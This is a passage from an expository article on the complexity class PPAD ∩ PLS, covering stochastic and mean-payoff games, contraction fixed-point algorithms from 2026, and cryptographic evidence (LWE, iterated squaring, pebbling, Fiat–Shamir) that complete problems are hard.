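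A black-box reduction from End-of-Potential-Line to UEOPL is therefore impossible, because it would let this algorithm solve the hard instances too. As with PPAD and PLS, a reduction that uses the circuits' descriptions could still exist, but the result makes it unlikely that P-matrix problems or unique sink orientations are complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. UEOPL still needs exponentially many queries in the worst case, and cryptographic assumptions imply that it is hard even when the circuits are visible.

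### What a natural complete problem would require

These problems might still be complete for UEOPL. Fearnley and colleagues consider unique sink orientations the most promising case, because One-Permutation Discrete Contraction remains complete on a cube. However, that problem requires a unique solution only on the faces that fix the last few coordinates. A ten-dimensional cube has 2,047 such faces, counting the corners and the cube itself, out of 59,049 in all. A reduction to unique sink orientations would have to ensure that every face has exactly one sink.

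For contractions, a reduction would also have to turn the discrete labels into a continuous function that brings all points closer together. The number of dimensions would have to grow with the input, because polynomial-time algorithms exist for any fixed number. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, completeness is doubtful, because the algorithm in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) would then solve every problem in UEOPL in quasipolynomial time. P-matrix problems are probably the hardest case to settle, because they reduce to unique sink orientations, so proving them complete would also prove unique sink orientations complete.

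Other natural problems are known to be at least as hard as UEOPL but may lie outside it. Suppose that inside a square, a red curve joins two opposite corners and a blue curve joins the other two. The curves must cross. Hollender, Maystre and Risse (2026) proved in *On Cutting Cakes and Crossing Curves* that finding a crossing is UEOPL-hard. They encoded the curves in the preferences of three people dividing a cake into connected pieces, so it is also UEOPL-hard to find a division where nobody envies anyone else by more than a tiny amount. Both problems are in PPAD, but nobody knows whether finding a crossing is in PLS.

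Simple stochastic games may belong to a class even smaller than UEOPL. The candidates for UEOPL-completeness have a unique solution only if the input satisfies a promise, for instance that a matrix is a P-matrix. Simple stochastic games can be stated so that every input has exactly one solution, so Fearnley and colleagues doubt that they are complete even for UEOPL.

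## Which problems in the class have turned out to be easier?

Membership in PPAD ∩ PLS puts only an upper limit on how hard a problem can be. Every total search problem with a polynomial-time algorithm belongs to the class, because the map g of a reduction can solve the original instance directly, without using the solution it receives. Each of the seven problems that Daskalakis and Papadimitriou placed in the class in 2011 could therefore have been complete, easy or something in between. Four are complete: KKT points of polynomials, network coordination games and both kinds of congestion game. In 2026, quasipolynomial-time and then polynomial-time algorithms appeared for simple stochastic games, two related families of games, and the contraction maps that underlie all three.

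### Three games on graphs

In each of these games, two players, Max and Min, move a token along the edges of a directed graph. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge when the token is there.

A simple stochastic game also has vertices where a fair coin chooses between two edges, and two end vertices, 0 and 1. Max wants the token to reach 1, and Min wants to prevent this. The value of a vertex is the probability that the token reaches 1 from there if both play as well as possible. Here is a game with four vertices besides the ends:

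| Vertex | Who decides | Next vertex | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Max | b or d | 3/4 |
| b | coin | c or 1 | 3/4 |
| c | Min | a or d | 1/2 |
| d | coin | 0 or 1 | 1/2 |

At c, Min should move to d. Moving back to a would give Max another try at b, and if Min did so every time, the token would eventually reach 1 with certainty.

In a mean-payoff game, Max and Min move a token along the edges of a graph forever, with no coin flips. Each edge carries a payment from Min to Max, and Max wants the long-run average payment to be high. Suppose that at vertex a, Max can stay and receive 1 or move to b and receive 4, while at b, Min can stay and pay 3 or move to a and pay 0. If both always move, the average payment is 2. Max would get only 1 per move by always staying at a, and Min would pay 3 per move by always staying at b, so both vertices have value 2.

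Both players have optimal strategies that always use the same edge from a given vertex (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026). When they play these strategies, the token ends up on a cycle, and the outcome is the cycle's average payment. Knowing the values is not enough to find these strategies. In the example, staying at a and moving to b both lead to a vertex of value 2, but staying at a forever earns only 1. Dorfman and Zwick proved in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that finding optimal strategies from the values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch.

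Stochastic mean-payoff games combine payments with random vertices. *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) shows that these games are polynomial-time equivalent to simple stochastic games.

Parity games come from formal verification, the study of how to prove that programs behave as specified. Each vertex has a whole-number weight, and Max wins if the largest weight that occurs infinitely often is even. Suppose Max owns vertex u, which has weight 0 and edges to v and w. Min owns v, which has weight 1 and edges to u and w. Vertex w has weight 2, and its only edge leads to v. Max wins by moving from u to w, because every cycle then contains w. If Max moved to v instead, Min could win by keeping the token on u and v, where the largest weight is 1.

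We can turn a parity game with n vertices into a mean-payoff game by making the payment (−n)ᵖ whenever the token leaves a vertex of weight p. On any cycle without repeated vertices, the payments at the largest weight outweigh all the others combined, so Max wins exactly when the average payment is positive. In the example, the payments at u, v and w are 1, −3 and 9. The cycle through all three has average 7/3, and the cycle through u and v has average −1.

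### Value equations

The values in the first example satisfy

v_a = max(v_b, v_d), v_b = (v_c + 1)/2, v_c = min(v_a, v_d), v_d = 1/2.

Let F be the map that computes the right-hand sides from a list of values. If no value changes by more than t, then no maximum, minimum or average changes by more than t. F is therefore nonexpansive in the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two points by the largest difference in any coordinate.

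A nonexpansive map can have many fixed points. For instance, if a Max vertex and a Min vertex lead only to each other, any common value satisfies their equations. The solution becomes unique if the game stops at 0 with a small probability δ before every move, because this multiplies the right-hand sides by 1 − δ and makes F a contraction. An exponentially small δ changes the values so little that we can recover the original ones from an approximate fixed point. This reduction to contraction maps puts simple stochastic games in PPAD ∩ PLS.

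For mean-payoff games, we discount future payments by a factor β < 1. In the two-vertex example, the equations become

v_a = max(1 + βv_a, 4 + βv_b) and v_b = min(3 + βv_b, βv_a),

and the right-hand sides form a contraction with factor β. For β = 0.99, the solution multiplied by 1 − β is about 2.01 at a and 1.99 at b, and both numbers approach 2 as β approaches 1. If all payments are integers, the true values are fractions with denominators of at most n, so a β close enough to 1 determines them exactly.

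The unique fixed point also explains why these games long looked easier than most hard problems. It is a short proof that a vertex has value at least 1/2, or that it doesn't, so deciding which is true is in NP ∩ co-NP. The problem is even in the smaller class UP ∩ co-UP, where every answer has exactly one valid proof. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) calls this the simplest argument for membership in UP ∩ co-UP.

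### Tarski fixed points

The map F is also monotone, meaning that raising some of the values never lowers any of the results. By Tarski's fixed-point theorem, every monotone map from a finite grid to itself has a fixed point. We can find one by starting at the lowest grid point and applying the map repeatedly. No coordinate ever falls, and at least one rises at each step until we reach a fixed point. In the four-vertex game, if we start with all values at 0, applying F five times gives the correct values.

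Finding a Tarski fixed point is in PLS because a local search that maximises the sum of the coordinates can find one. In 2020 Kousha Etessami, Christos Papadimitriou, Aviad Rubinstein and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that the problem is also in PPAD and that simple stochastic games reduce to it.

The general Tarski problem appears to be harder than the games. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* reports a recent lower bound of (log n)^(c·log d) queries, for some constant c > 0, on a d-dimensional grid with n points per side. This bound grows faster than any polynomial in d and log n, and it holds even for randomised algorithms and even when the map has a single fixed point. Contractions in the maximum norm, by contrast, need only polynomially many queries.

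### The state of the games before 2026

If each application of a contraction multiplies distances by at most 1 − γ, repeating it finds an ε-approximate fixed point in about (1/γ)·log(1/ε) steps. For mean-payoff games, 1/γ need only be polynomial in the number of vertices and the largest payment, and Zwick and Paterson (1996) used this kind of iteration to solve them in time polynomial in both numbers. But a payment with 100 binary digits can be nearly 2¹⁰⁰, so the algorithm is slow when payments are large, as they are in the games built from parity games. Zwick and Paterson also reduced mean-payoff games to simple stochastic games, which have random vertices. These can make iteration even slower, because a single random vertex can require a discount factor exponentially close to 1.

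Vladimir Gurvich, Alexander Karzanov and Leonid Khachiyan asked in 1988 whether mean-payoff games have a polynomial-time algorithm. For decades, the best general algorithms for these games and for simple stochastic games were randomised and took subexponential time, with √n rather than n in the exponent. All known deterministic ones took exponential time. In *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*, Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues counted the games among the rare combinatorial problems in NP ∩ co-NP for which it was a major open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

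Parity games were the first to turn out easier, when Cristian Calude and four colleagues found a quasipolynomial algorithm for them in 2017, according to Computational Complexity. Quasipolynomial time is 2^((log L)ᶜ) for inputs of length L and some constant c, which is between polynomial and exponential time. The algorithm did not help with the other games. Allamigeon, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* that nobody knows a polynomial-time reduction from mean-payoff games back to parity games.

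Policy iteration, which starts with arbitrary strategies and keeps switching to edges that improve them, solves most instances quickly in practice. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) explains this for games without random vertices. After a small random change to the payments in any such game, a variant of policy iteration takes polynomial time on average. The result cannot extend to games with random vertices, where policy iteration can take more than polynomial time after such changes, even with only one player.

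### Few queries but long computations

For general contractions in the maximum norm, the difficulty is that a query gives only partly reliable directions. Let x* be the fixed point, q the queried point, and i the coordinate in which q is furthest from x*. Then

|fᵢ(q) − x*ᵢ| ≤ (1 − γ)·|qᵢ − x*ᵢ|,

so f moves qᵢ towards x*ᵢ. In every other coordinate, f may move q away from x*, and the algorithm does not know which coordinate is i.

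Chen, Li and Yannakakis had earlier found an algorithm that handles this with O(k log(1/ε)) queries in k dimensions. It tracks the region where the fixed point may lie and queries a "balanced" point of that region, chosen so that the answer rules out a substantial part of it. Finding a balanced point is also a fixed-point problem, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution. The algorithm finds one by brute force, which can take (1/ε)ᵏ steps between queries.

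In 2026 they noticed that the map whose fixed points are balanced points is also nonexpansive in the maximum norm. An older algorithm for such maps can therefore replace the brute force, reducing the total time to (k log(1/ε))^O(k). This is still exponential in k, but a second result by Chen and colleagues turned the small number of queries into a faster algorithm.

Their decomposition theorem splits the coordinates into two blocks. An outer algorithm searches for the coordinates in the second block. For each query, an inner algorithm fixes those coordinates at the queried values and finds a point where f leaves the first block almost unchanged. The second block of f's value at that point answers the query.

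The inner problem can have many solutions, and careless choices would give the outer algorithm inconsistent answers. Each new inner solution must therefore be no further from an earlier one than the two corresponding outer queries are from each other. In the maximum norm, each of these conditions confines the new solution to a box around an earlier one. Any two of these boxes intersect, and boxes that intersect pairwise all share a point, so the inner algorithm can search their intersection.

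The inner algorithm runs once per outer query, so the outer algorithm can be slow if it makes few queries. Haslebacher and Feodorov used this to divide k coordinates into about √k blocks of √k coordinates each. Nesting the blocks multiplies their query counts but not their running times, and the total is (k log(1/ε))^O(√k). This gave the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games and mean-payoff games.

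### Quasipolynomial time

Shortly afterwards, an unreleased OpenAI model produced quasipolynomial algorithms for all three kinds of game. The preprint on deterministic mean-payoff games is dated 25 September 2026. OpenAI published it in early October with one on stochastic games, as part of a release of 722 manuscripts that *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release, groups the results with parity games under one heading. For stochastic mean-payoff games with an L-bit input, the algorithm finds the vertices of non-negative value in 2^O((log L)²) steps. Subtracting a constant from all payments and running it again shows which values are at least that constant.

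These algorithms rely on the monotonicity of the value equations. In the same month, Ashkan Soleymani and Gabriele Farina showed in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* that monotonicity is unnecessary. They find an ε-approximate fixed point of any nonexpansive map in d dimensions in time

log(1/ε)^O(log² d).

The algorithm keeps a cube of side D that contains the fixed point. In every round, it moves one of the two faces in each coordinate inwards by D/8. At least one of the two moves keeps the fixed point in the cube, because the point cannot be within D/8 of both faces. If it is farther than that from both, either move works. The label that determines which face to move therefore only has to be correct when the fixed point lies within D/8 of a face. Each round shrinks the cube's sides to 7/8 of their length, so 260 rounds are enough for ε = 2⁻⁵⁰.

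The labels come from a vote. A subroutine first produces "thin" labels, which are reliable only when the fixed point is extremely close to a face. It splits the coordinates of a box by side length into a narrow half and a wide half. It fixes the wide coordinates at the centre of the box and finds the fixed point of the remaining contraction, then repeats this with the halves exchanged. The algorithm solves these smaller problems recursively, and each call halves the number of coordinates, so the recursion is only about log d levels deep.

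Soleymani and Farina obtain reliable labels further from the faces by adapting AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Their algorithm computes thin labels for several boxes and takes a majority vote in each coordinate.

They called it a central open question whether the same problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, and noted that such an algorithm would solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time.

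### Polynomial time

The technique for such an algorithm came from linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method may perform more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the input have more digits. The number of operations a strongly polynomial algorithm needs depends only on the number of variables and constraints. OpenAI published such an algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. Allamigeon and others had already linked the two subjects in 2014 by proving that a strongly polynomial algorithm of a certain combinatorial type, which includes many versions of the simplex method, would solve mean-payoff games in polynomial time.

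*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) uses a different connection, through a part of OpenAI's algorithm called the extremal-price construction. In this construction, there are d goods, each with a hidden target price. The algorithm proposes prices and receives a label for each good, either "too high" or "too low". Only the label of the good whose price is furthest from its target has to be correct, and the algorithm has no information about which good that is. It still finds prices close to all the targets in time polynomial in d and the number of digits.

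The algorithm does this with exponentially many imaginary experts, each of whom guesses the targets for a few goods. Experts gain or lose wealth depending on how well their guesses fit the labels, and the algorithm chooses prices at which their total wealth cannot grow. If the prices kept missing a target, the experts with correct guesses would eventually own more than the total, which is impossible. The algorithm can handle so many experts by grouping those that behave alike.

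A query to a contraction gives this kind of information, with the coordinates of the fixed point as the target prices. Lu and colleagues therefore obtain an algorithm that finds an approximate fixed point of any map that is nonexpansive in the maximum norm, in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε). This answers the question Soleymani and Farina had raised the month before. The algorithm solves simple stochastic games in polynomial time when applied to the value equations with a small stopping probability. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among that week's results.

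The algorithm is not practical, since the bound on the number of queries grows like d⁶⁰. For ten coordinates, this is already 10⁶⁰.

Lu and colleagues use the fixed-point algorithm to prove a stronger result for games with few random vertices. For a stochastic mean-payoff game of size N with k random vertices, they find the exact values and optimal strategies in

N^O(2ᵏ)

arithmetic operations, however many digits the payments and probabilities have. For fixed k, this is strongly polynomial. With k = 0 it covers deterministic mean-payoff games, and hence parity games.

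The method for games without random vertices begins with arbitrary strategies for a discounted version of the game. In the two-vertex example, suppose both players start by always staying. With little discounting, Max's strategy then guarantees an average of at least 1, and Min's guarantees an average of at most 3. The algorithm takes the midpoint of the two guarantees and solves a nonexpansive fixed-point problem to find corrections of at most a quarter of the gap between them. Both players switch to the edges the solution indicates wherever this improves their guarantee, and the largest gap at least halves.

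Halving alone would not give a strongly polynomial bound, since huge payments could create a huge initial gap. But each possible gap is a combination, with small integer coefficients, of polynomially many fixed numbers, which limits its possible sizes. For example, a combination of 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ with integer coefficients between −9 and 9 has absolute value either below 10 or above 10⁹⁹. In general, the gaps fall into polynomially many such ranges, and each allows only polynomially many halvings.

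The algorithm replaces a random vertex with an end vertex of unknown value x. Only one x equals the resulting average value of the vertices that might come next. The algorithm solves the simpler game with x as a symbol. When it has to compare two expressions, it solves the game again with x set to the number that makes them equal, and the result shows whether the true x is above or below that number. Each random vertex therefore roughly squares the running time, which explains the exponent 2ᵏ.

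### What the algorithms imply for complete problems

None of these algorithms helps directly with KKT points or mixed equilibria of congestion games, because the stochastic games reduce to those problems and no reduction is known in the other direction. Such a reduction would make the stochastic games complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, and every problem in the class would then have a polynomial-time algorithm. The quasipolynomial algorithms of October had already made completeness implausible, because it would have meant that every problem in the class could be solved in quasipolynomial time.

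Query bounds had already ruled out the usual kind of reduction, a black-box one, from finding a KKT point on the unit square to finding a fixed point of a contraction in the maximum norm. Such a reduction would find a KKT point with a number of queries polynomial in the number of bits in ε, but the problem requires exponentially many.

This argument also has to cover circuits that do not compute a contraction, for which two points that violate the contraction condition count as a solution. Suppose a deterministic algorithm fails on such a circuit, although no two of the points it queried, including its output, violate the condition. Then we can extend the answers it received, one coordinate at a time, to a contraction on the whole cube. The algorithm would also fail on this contraction, which contradicts its guarantee. So whenever the algorithm fails, two of the points it queried violate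 the condition.

Only some contraction problems have turned out to be easy, however. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for the maximum norm and the Euclidean distance. If the distance between two points is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, polynomially many queries are enough, but the best algorithms that Soleymani and Farina list take time exponential in the number of dimensions. The problem Banach, where a circuit in the input defines the distance, is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. Researchers have either solved each of the seven candidates from 2011 in polynomial time, at least for the usual distances, or proved it complete, except for linear complementarity with a P-matrix.

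## What evidence is there that complete problems have no fast algorithm?

If P = NP, every problem in PPAD ∩ PLS has a polynomial-time algorithm, so proving that the complete problems have none would also prove P ≠ NP. Nobody knows how to do that, and the existing evidence is weaker. Lower bounds on the number of queries need no assumptions, but they apply only to algorithms that cannot read the circuits in the input. Reductions from cryptography apply to all algorithms but assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard. Another piece of evidence is that nobody has found a fast algorithm.

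### A hidden path

In 2017 Hubáček and Yogev proved the first query lower bound for continuous local search. Every algorithm that solves Continuous-Localopt to n binary digits of precision needs a number of queries exponential in n, even if it is randomized and has unlimited computation between queries.

Their proof uses the variant of End-of-Line in which a circuit gives each vertex's distance from the start. Each hard instance contains one long path, based on a construction by Shengyu Zhang. Each vertex is a string of n bits, divided into two parts of roughly equal length. The first part performs a random walk by flipping one random bit at a time. The second part is a clock that runs through a fixed sequence without repetition, so the path never meets itself.

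An algorithm can follow the path from the start, but that takes about 2^(n/2) steps. It can also try to jump ahead. It can compute what the clock will show at any later time, but by then the random walk has scrambled the other bits, and a guess at them is right with probability only about 2^(−n/2). The distances don't help, because they can already be computed from the clock. Hubáček and Yogev prove a lower bound of order 2^(n/2)/√n queries, which is about 10¹⁴ for n = 100. Drawing the path as a staircase in the square carries the bound over to Continuous-Localopt. The later bounds for stationary points on the square are sharper but have the same limitation.

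These instances are limited as evidence because they are not possible inputs to the real problem. A real input is a small circuit, which an algorithm may read. A random path with 2⁵⁰ steps involves about 2⁵⁰ random choices, so almost no such path has a small circuit that describes it.

Suppose we build a similar path from a short rule. We number the positions from 1 to T and give position i the tag F_k(i), where F is a scrambling function and k is a secret key of, say, 128 bits. The successor circuit takes a position i and a tag, and if the tag is correct, it outputs i + 1 with its tag. Someone who can only query this circuit has to follow the path one step at a time, because the later tags look random. But the circuit contains k, and anyone who extracts it can compute the last tag immediately.

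An obfuscator is a program that rewrites a circuit so that it still computes the same function but hides how it does so. An ideal obfuscator would make reading the rewritten circuit no more useful than querying it, so query lower bounds would apply to all fast algorithms. In 2004, Tim Abbott, Daniel Kane and Paul Valiant argued that PPAD is hard, assuming that ideal obfuscators exist. However, Boaz Barak and colleagues had already proved that no obfuscator can be ideal for every circuit. Later work starts from weaker assumptions and uses a different argument to show that no fast algorithm can find where the walk ends.

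### Seven steps with three pebbles

The argument needs a long computation x₁ → x₂ → … → x_T. Each step must be easy to compute, there must be no shortcut to the last state, and anyone must be able to check quickly whether a given string is the i-th state.

Repeated squaring modulo a product of two primes meets the first two conditions, as far as anyone knows. With N = 253 = 11 · 23, seven squarings of 3 give

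3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71.

Anyone who knows the factors 11 and 23 can reduce exponents modulo 10 · 22 = 220. Since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is 56 modulo 220, squaring 3 a thousand times gives 3⁵⁶ modulo 253. When N has hundreds of digits, its factors are hard to find, and without them nobody knows a method much faster than repeated squaring.

To turn such a computation into an End-of-Line instance, we also need a circuit that computes the previous state from the current one. Undoing a squaring means taking a square root modulo N, which is as hard as factoring N. If each vertex stored every state so far, we could go back by deleting the last one, but the vertices would become exponentially long.

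Charles Bennett's work on reversible computation offers a way to store far fewer states. It amounts to a game in which a pebble on position i means that the vertex stores the i-th state. We may place or remove a pebble on position i only if position i − 1 has a pebble, or if i = 1. The same rule governs placing and removing, so we can undo every move. With three pebbles, we reach position 7 in 13 moves:

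| Move | Positions with pebbles | Stored states |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 9, 81 |
| 3 | 2 | 81 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 81, 236 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 81, 236, 36 |
| 6 | 2, 4 | 81, 36 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 4 | 9, 81, 36 |
| 8 | 1, 4 | 9, 36 |
| 9 | 4 | 36 |
| 10 | 4, 5 | 36, 31 |
| 11 | 4, 5, 6 | 36, 31, 202 |
| 12 | 4, 6 | 36, 202 |
| 13 | 4, 6, 7 | 36, 202, 71 |

The first four moves reach position 3 with two pebbles, and the fifth puts the third pebble on position 4. Moves 6 to 9 undo the first four moves, which frees two pebbles, and the last four moves repeat them from position 4. In general, n pebbles reach position 2ⁿ − 1 in

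g(n) = 3g(n − 1) + 1 = (3ⁿ − 1)/2

moves. With 100 pebbles, a computation of about 10³⁰ steps becomes a path of about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ vertices, none of which stores more than 100 states.

The rows of the table are the vertices of the path. Each row determines the next and the previous one, which gives the circuits S and P and puts the problem in PPAD. Hubáček and Yogev noticed that a row also determines how many moves have led to it, and this number can serve as the potential that puts the problem in PLS. To find the number, we look at the middle position, 4. If it is empty, the number is the count of moves on positions 1 to 3. If it has a pebble and there are others to its left, we are undoing the moves on positions 1 to 3, and the number is 9 minus the count for the left side. If it has a pebble and there are none to its left, the number is 9 plus the count for the right side. Each side is a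 smaller game of the same kind, so we count its moves the same way. For example, if the pebbles are on 4 and 6, the count for the right side is 3, so 12 moves have led to the row.

This construction works only if the stored states can be checked. Without such checks, someone could write down a vertex with the made-up state 100 on position 4. Playing the game backwards from there, we would soon find that the true third state does not lead to 100, and the path would stop at an end that is easy to find. A circuit that can check states isolates all such vertices. Only one path remains, and the only solution is its last vertex, which contains the result of the computation.

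### Making the states checkable

Repeated squaring does not come with a way to check states, so each state needs a short proof. Krzysztof Pietrzak found a suitable kind of proof. Suppose someone claims that T squarings turn g into h. They first name the midpoint μ, reached after T/2 squarings. This leaves two claims of half the length, which the checker combines with a random number r into the single claim that T/2 squarings turn

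g′ = gʳμ into h′ = μʳh.

For example, modulo 253, four squarings turn 3 into 36, with midpoint 81. For r = 2, g′ is 223 and h′ is 147, and two squarings turn 223 into 147. If either half is false, the combined claim is also false for all but a few values of r, provided N has a suitable form. Repeating the procedure about log T times leaves a claim short enough to check directly.

A vertex has to contain the whole proof, so the prover can't interact with a checker. The Fiat–Shamir transform therefore replaces the checker's random value r with a hash of the claim and the proof so far. A cheating prover can now compute r in advance and search for a false claim whose hash is one of the few values that let it pass. The transform is sound if no fast algorithm can find such a claim.

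It must also be hard to find a second valid proof of a true claim, since a second proof would give another vertex and perhaps another path with an easy end. *How hard are verifiable delay functions?* (2022) describes a relaxed version of the problem that accepts vertices off the main path as solutions. Instances of this version can stay hard even if such vertices exist, as long as nobody can find one. Finally, we must be able to merge the proofs for successive stretches into one short proof, or each vertex would have to store too many proofs.

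### How strong are the assumptions?

Hubáček and Yogev proved that PPAD ∩ PLS is hard if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way permutations exist. A one-way permutation is a one-to-one scrambling of strings that is easy to compute but hard to undo. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no fast algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. This guarantee is enough to hide the key in the tagged path, whose states are positions with their tags. But the best-founded constructions of such obfuscators rely on three specific problems all being hard, and Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues note in *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* that these assumptions have received less scrutiny than others in cryptography.

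*Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir* (2019) avoids obfuscation. Its long computation counts the satisfying assignments of a formula in exponentially many small steps, and each state carries a proof based on the sumcheck protocol, an older method for verifying large sums. Counting satisfying assignments is at least as hard as SAT, so it is very safe to assume that the computation has no shortcut. The soundness of Fiat–Shamir is less certain. The transform is sound if the hash function is truly random, but researchers have found protocols for which it fails with actual hash functions. These protocols were all contrived until *How to prove false statements* presented a practical attack. In the 2019 paper, the proof that a hash function is suitable for sumcheck relies on the assumption that certain encryption schemes have almost the best security possible.

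Jawale, Kalai and colleagues (2020) replaced this with a standard assumption in *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*. In learning with errors (LWE), the task is to find secret numbers from many equations such as

4s₁ + 9s₂ ≈ 7 (mod 13),

each of which is off by a small random error. Without the errors, ordinary elimination would solve the equations. Jawale and colleagues assume that LWE is sub-exponentially hard, meaning that even algorithms with running time 2^(nᶜ), for some constant c > 0, fail. Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *SNARGs and PPAD Hardness from the Decisional Diffie-Hellman Assumption*, make an equally strong assumption about a different problem, which is to tell g^(ab) from a random element when given g, gᵃ and gᵇ. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, but nobody knows how it would solve LWE.

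Most cryptography assumes only that polynomial-time algorithms fail. Bitansky and colleagues proved that complete problems are hard if this assumption holds for both LWE and repeated squaring. The main difficulty was ruling out a second valid proof of the same claim. The hash functions that LWE provides work when r has few possible values, but then a cheating prover has a real chance of success. Running many independent copies of the proof makes false claims hard to prove, but it does not prevent second proofs, because changing a single copy produces one.

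They therefore used a protocol that mixes the copies, so that a cheat in one spreads to the others. It starts with λ claims, splits each into two halves, and forms λ new claims by multiplying random selections of the 2λ halves. If even one half is false, each new claim is false with probability at least 1/2, so all of them are true with probability at most 2^(−λ). The resulting hard instances lie even in UEOPL, the subclass for problems with a single solution. In *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025) also assume only polynomial hardness for LWE, and they replace repeated squaring with a widely believed assumption from complexity theory.

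Several of these papers state their results for PPAD, but counting pebble moves extends such results to PPAD ∩ PLS. They also prove that the instances are hard on average, which is stronger than worst-case hardness. With obfuscation, whoever generates an instance has to keep the key secret, but the instances of Bitansky and colleagues remain hard even for someone who knows every random choice used to generate them.

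However, the hard instances are all artificial circuits that check cryptographic proofs. The completeness theorems translate these circuits into congestion games or markets for chores, but the resulting games and markets encode the full circuits and look nothing like those that economists study.

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues still based the hardness of complete problems on LWE, obfuscation and Fiat–Shamir. The following month, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms. If the weaknesses affect factoring or Diffie–Hellman problems, the results that use repeated squaring or Diffie–Hellman give weaker evidence of hardness, or none. The companies said that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US agency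 NIST, some of which rely on structured versions of LWE, and that they are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, the field to which LWE belongs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an earlier attack that significantly weakened the signature scheme HAWK, but HAWK relies on a different lattice problem from LWE.

### Decades of failure

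Fearnley and colleagues' argument from Either-Solution relies on the fact that researchers have failed for decades to find fast algorithms for PPAD-complete and PLS-complete problems. But most of those attempts dealt with each class separately, and researchers have studied the intersection in its own right only since 2011.

Babichenko and Rubinstein also point out that the intersection lies "quite low" among the classes of total search problems, so before the completeness results, any of its natural members could plausibly have had a polynomial-time algorithm. Even if every problem in the class were easy, finding Nash equilibria of general games and pure equilibria of congestion games could both still be hard. The failure to find fast algorithms for those two problems is therefore only indirect evidence that the class below them is hard.

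Simple stochastic games and mean-payoff games had no known fast algorithms for decades, until 2026, so a long record of failed attempts can be weak evidence that a problem is hard. But there had been signs that those games were easier, such as the small number of queries needed to find fixed points of the contraction maps behind them. By contrast, a fast algorithm for finding KKT points on the unit square would have to use information about the circuits that it could not get by running them.

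Expert opinion has erred in the other direction as well, with the refuted conjectures that Continuous-Localopt and End-of-Potential-Line were not complete.

The belief that LWE is hard also rests on failed attempts to solve it, but these attempts have tested it more severely. People have strong incentives to break LWE because it protects real communications, and cryptographers test it on random instances of the kind the reductions use. A fast algorithm for finding where gradient descent stops would break LWE or one of the assumptions used with it, so the cryptographic results are much better evidence than the lack of progress on KKT points alone.

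### Typical instances

Even if the complete problems are hard in the worst case, most instances that arise in practice could be easy. Researchers study this possibility with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses an instance and a little random noise is then added to it. They have applied it to local search in network coordination games. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a mixed equilibrium in these games is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS.

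Local Max-Cut becomes one such game if two players joined by an edge of weight w both receive w for choosing different sides. A player who switches sides gains a sum of edge weights, some added and some subtracted. Local search can take exponentially many steps if an adversary balances the weights so that these gains are tiny.

Noise upsets the balance. Suppose it spreads each weight evenly over an interval of width 1/φ. Whatever the other weights in a sum are, the last one has to fall into a range of length ε for the gain to lie between 0 and ε, and the probability of this is at most φε. If each of n players has d edges, there are at most n · 2ᵈ different sums. The probability that any of them gives a positive gain of less than ε is therefore at most

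n · 2ᵈ · φε.

If 100 players have five edges each, with weights between 0 and 1 and noise of width 0.1, the probability that some improving switch adds less than ε = 1/320,000 to the cut is at most 10%. So with probability at least 90%, every switch local search makes adds at least ε. The cut's weight cannot exceed 250, so the search then stops within 80 million switches. Yet Robert Elsässer and Tobias Tscheuschner proved that Local Max-Cut is PLS-complete even if no player has more than five edges.

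When players have many edges, 2ᵈ is too large for this argument, so researchers instead bound the total gain over long runs of switches. Michael Etscheid and Heiko Röglin used this approach to show that local search on any graph with noisy weights takes at most quasipolynomial time on average. Omer Angel and colleagues improved this to polynomial time for graphs where every two vertices share an edge. Shant Boodaghians, Rucha Kulkarni and Ruta Mehta proved corresponding results for network coordination games where each player has a fixed number of actions.

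These algorithms find pure equilibria, which are also mixed equilibria, so they solve noisy versions of a problem that is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. This does not contradict the problem's hardness, because the hard games encode a computation in exponentially small payoff differences, which even slight noise erases. An equilibrium of the noisy game is only an approximate equilibrium of the original, with an error comparable to the noise, and local search can find such an approximation quickly even without noise. The cryptographic instances are hard on average as circuits, but after a reduction turns them into coordination games, they too depend on payoffs that nobody could measure precisely enough in practice.
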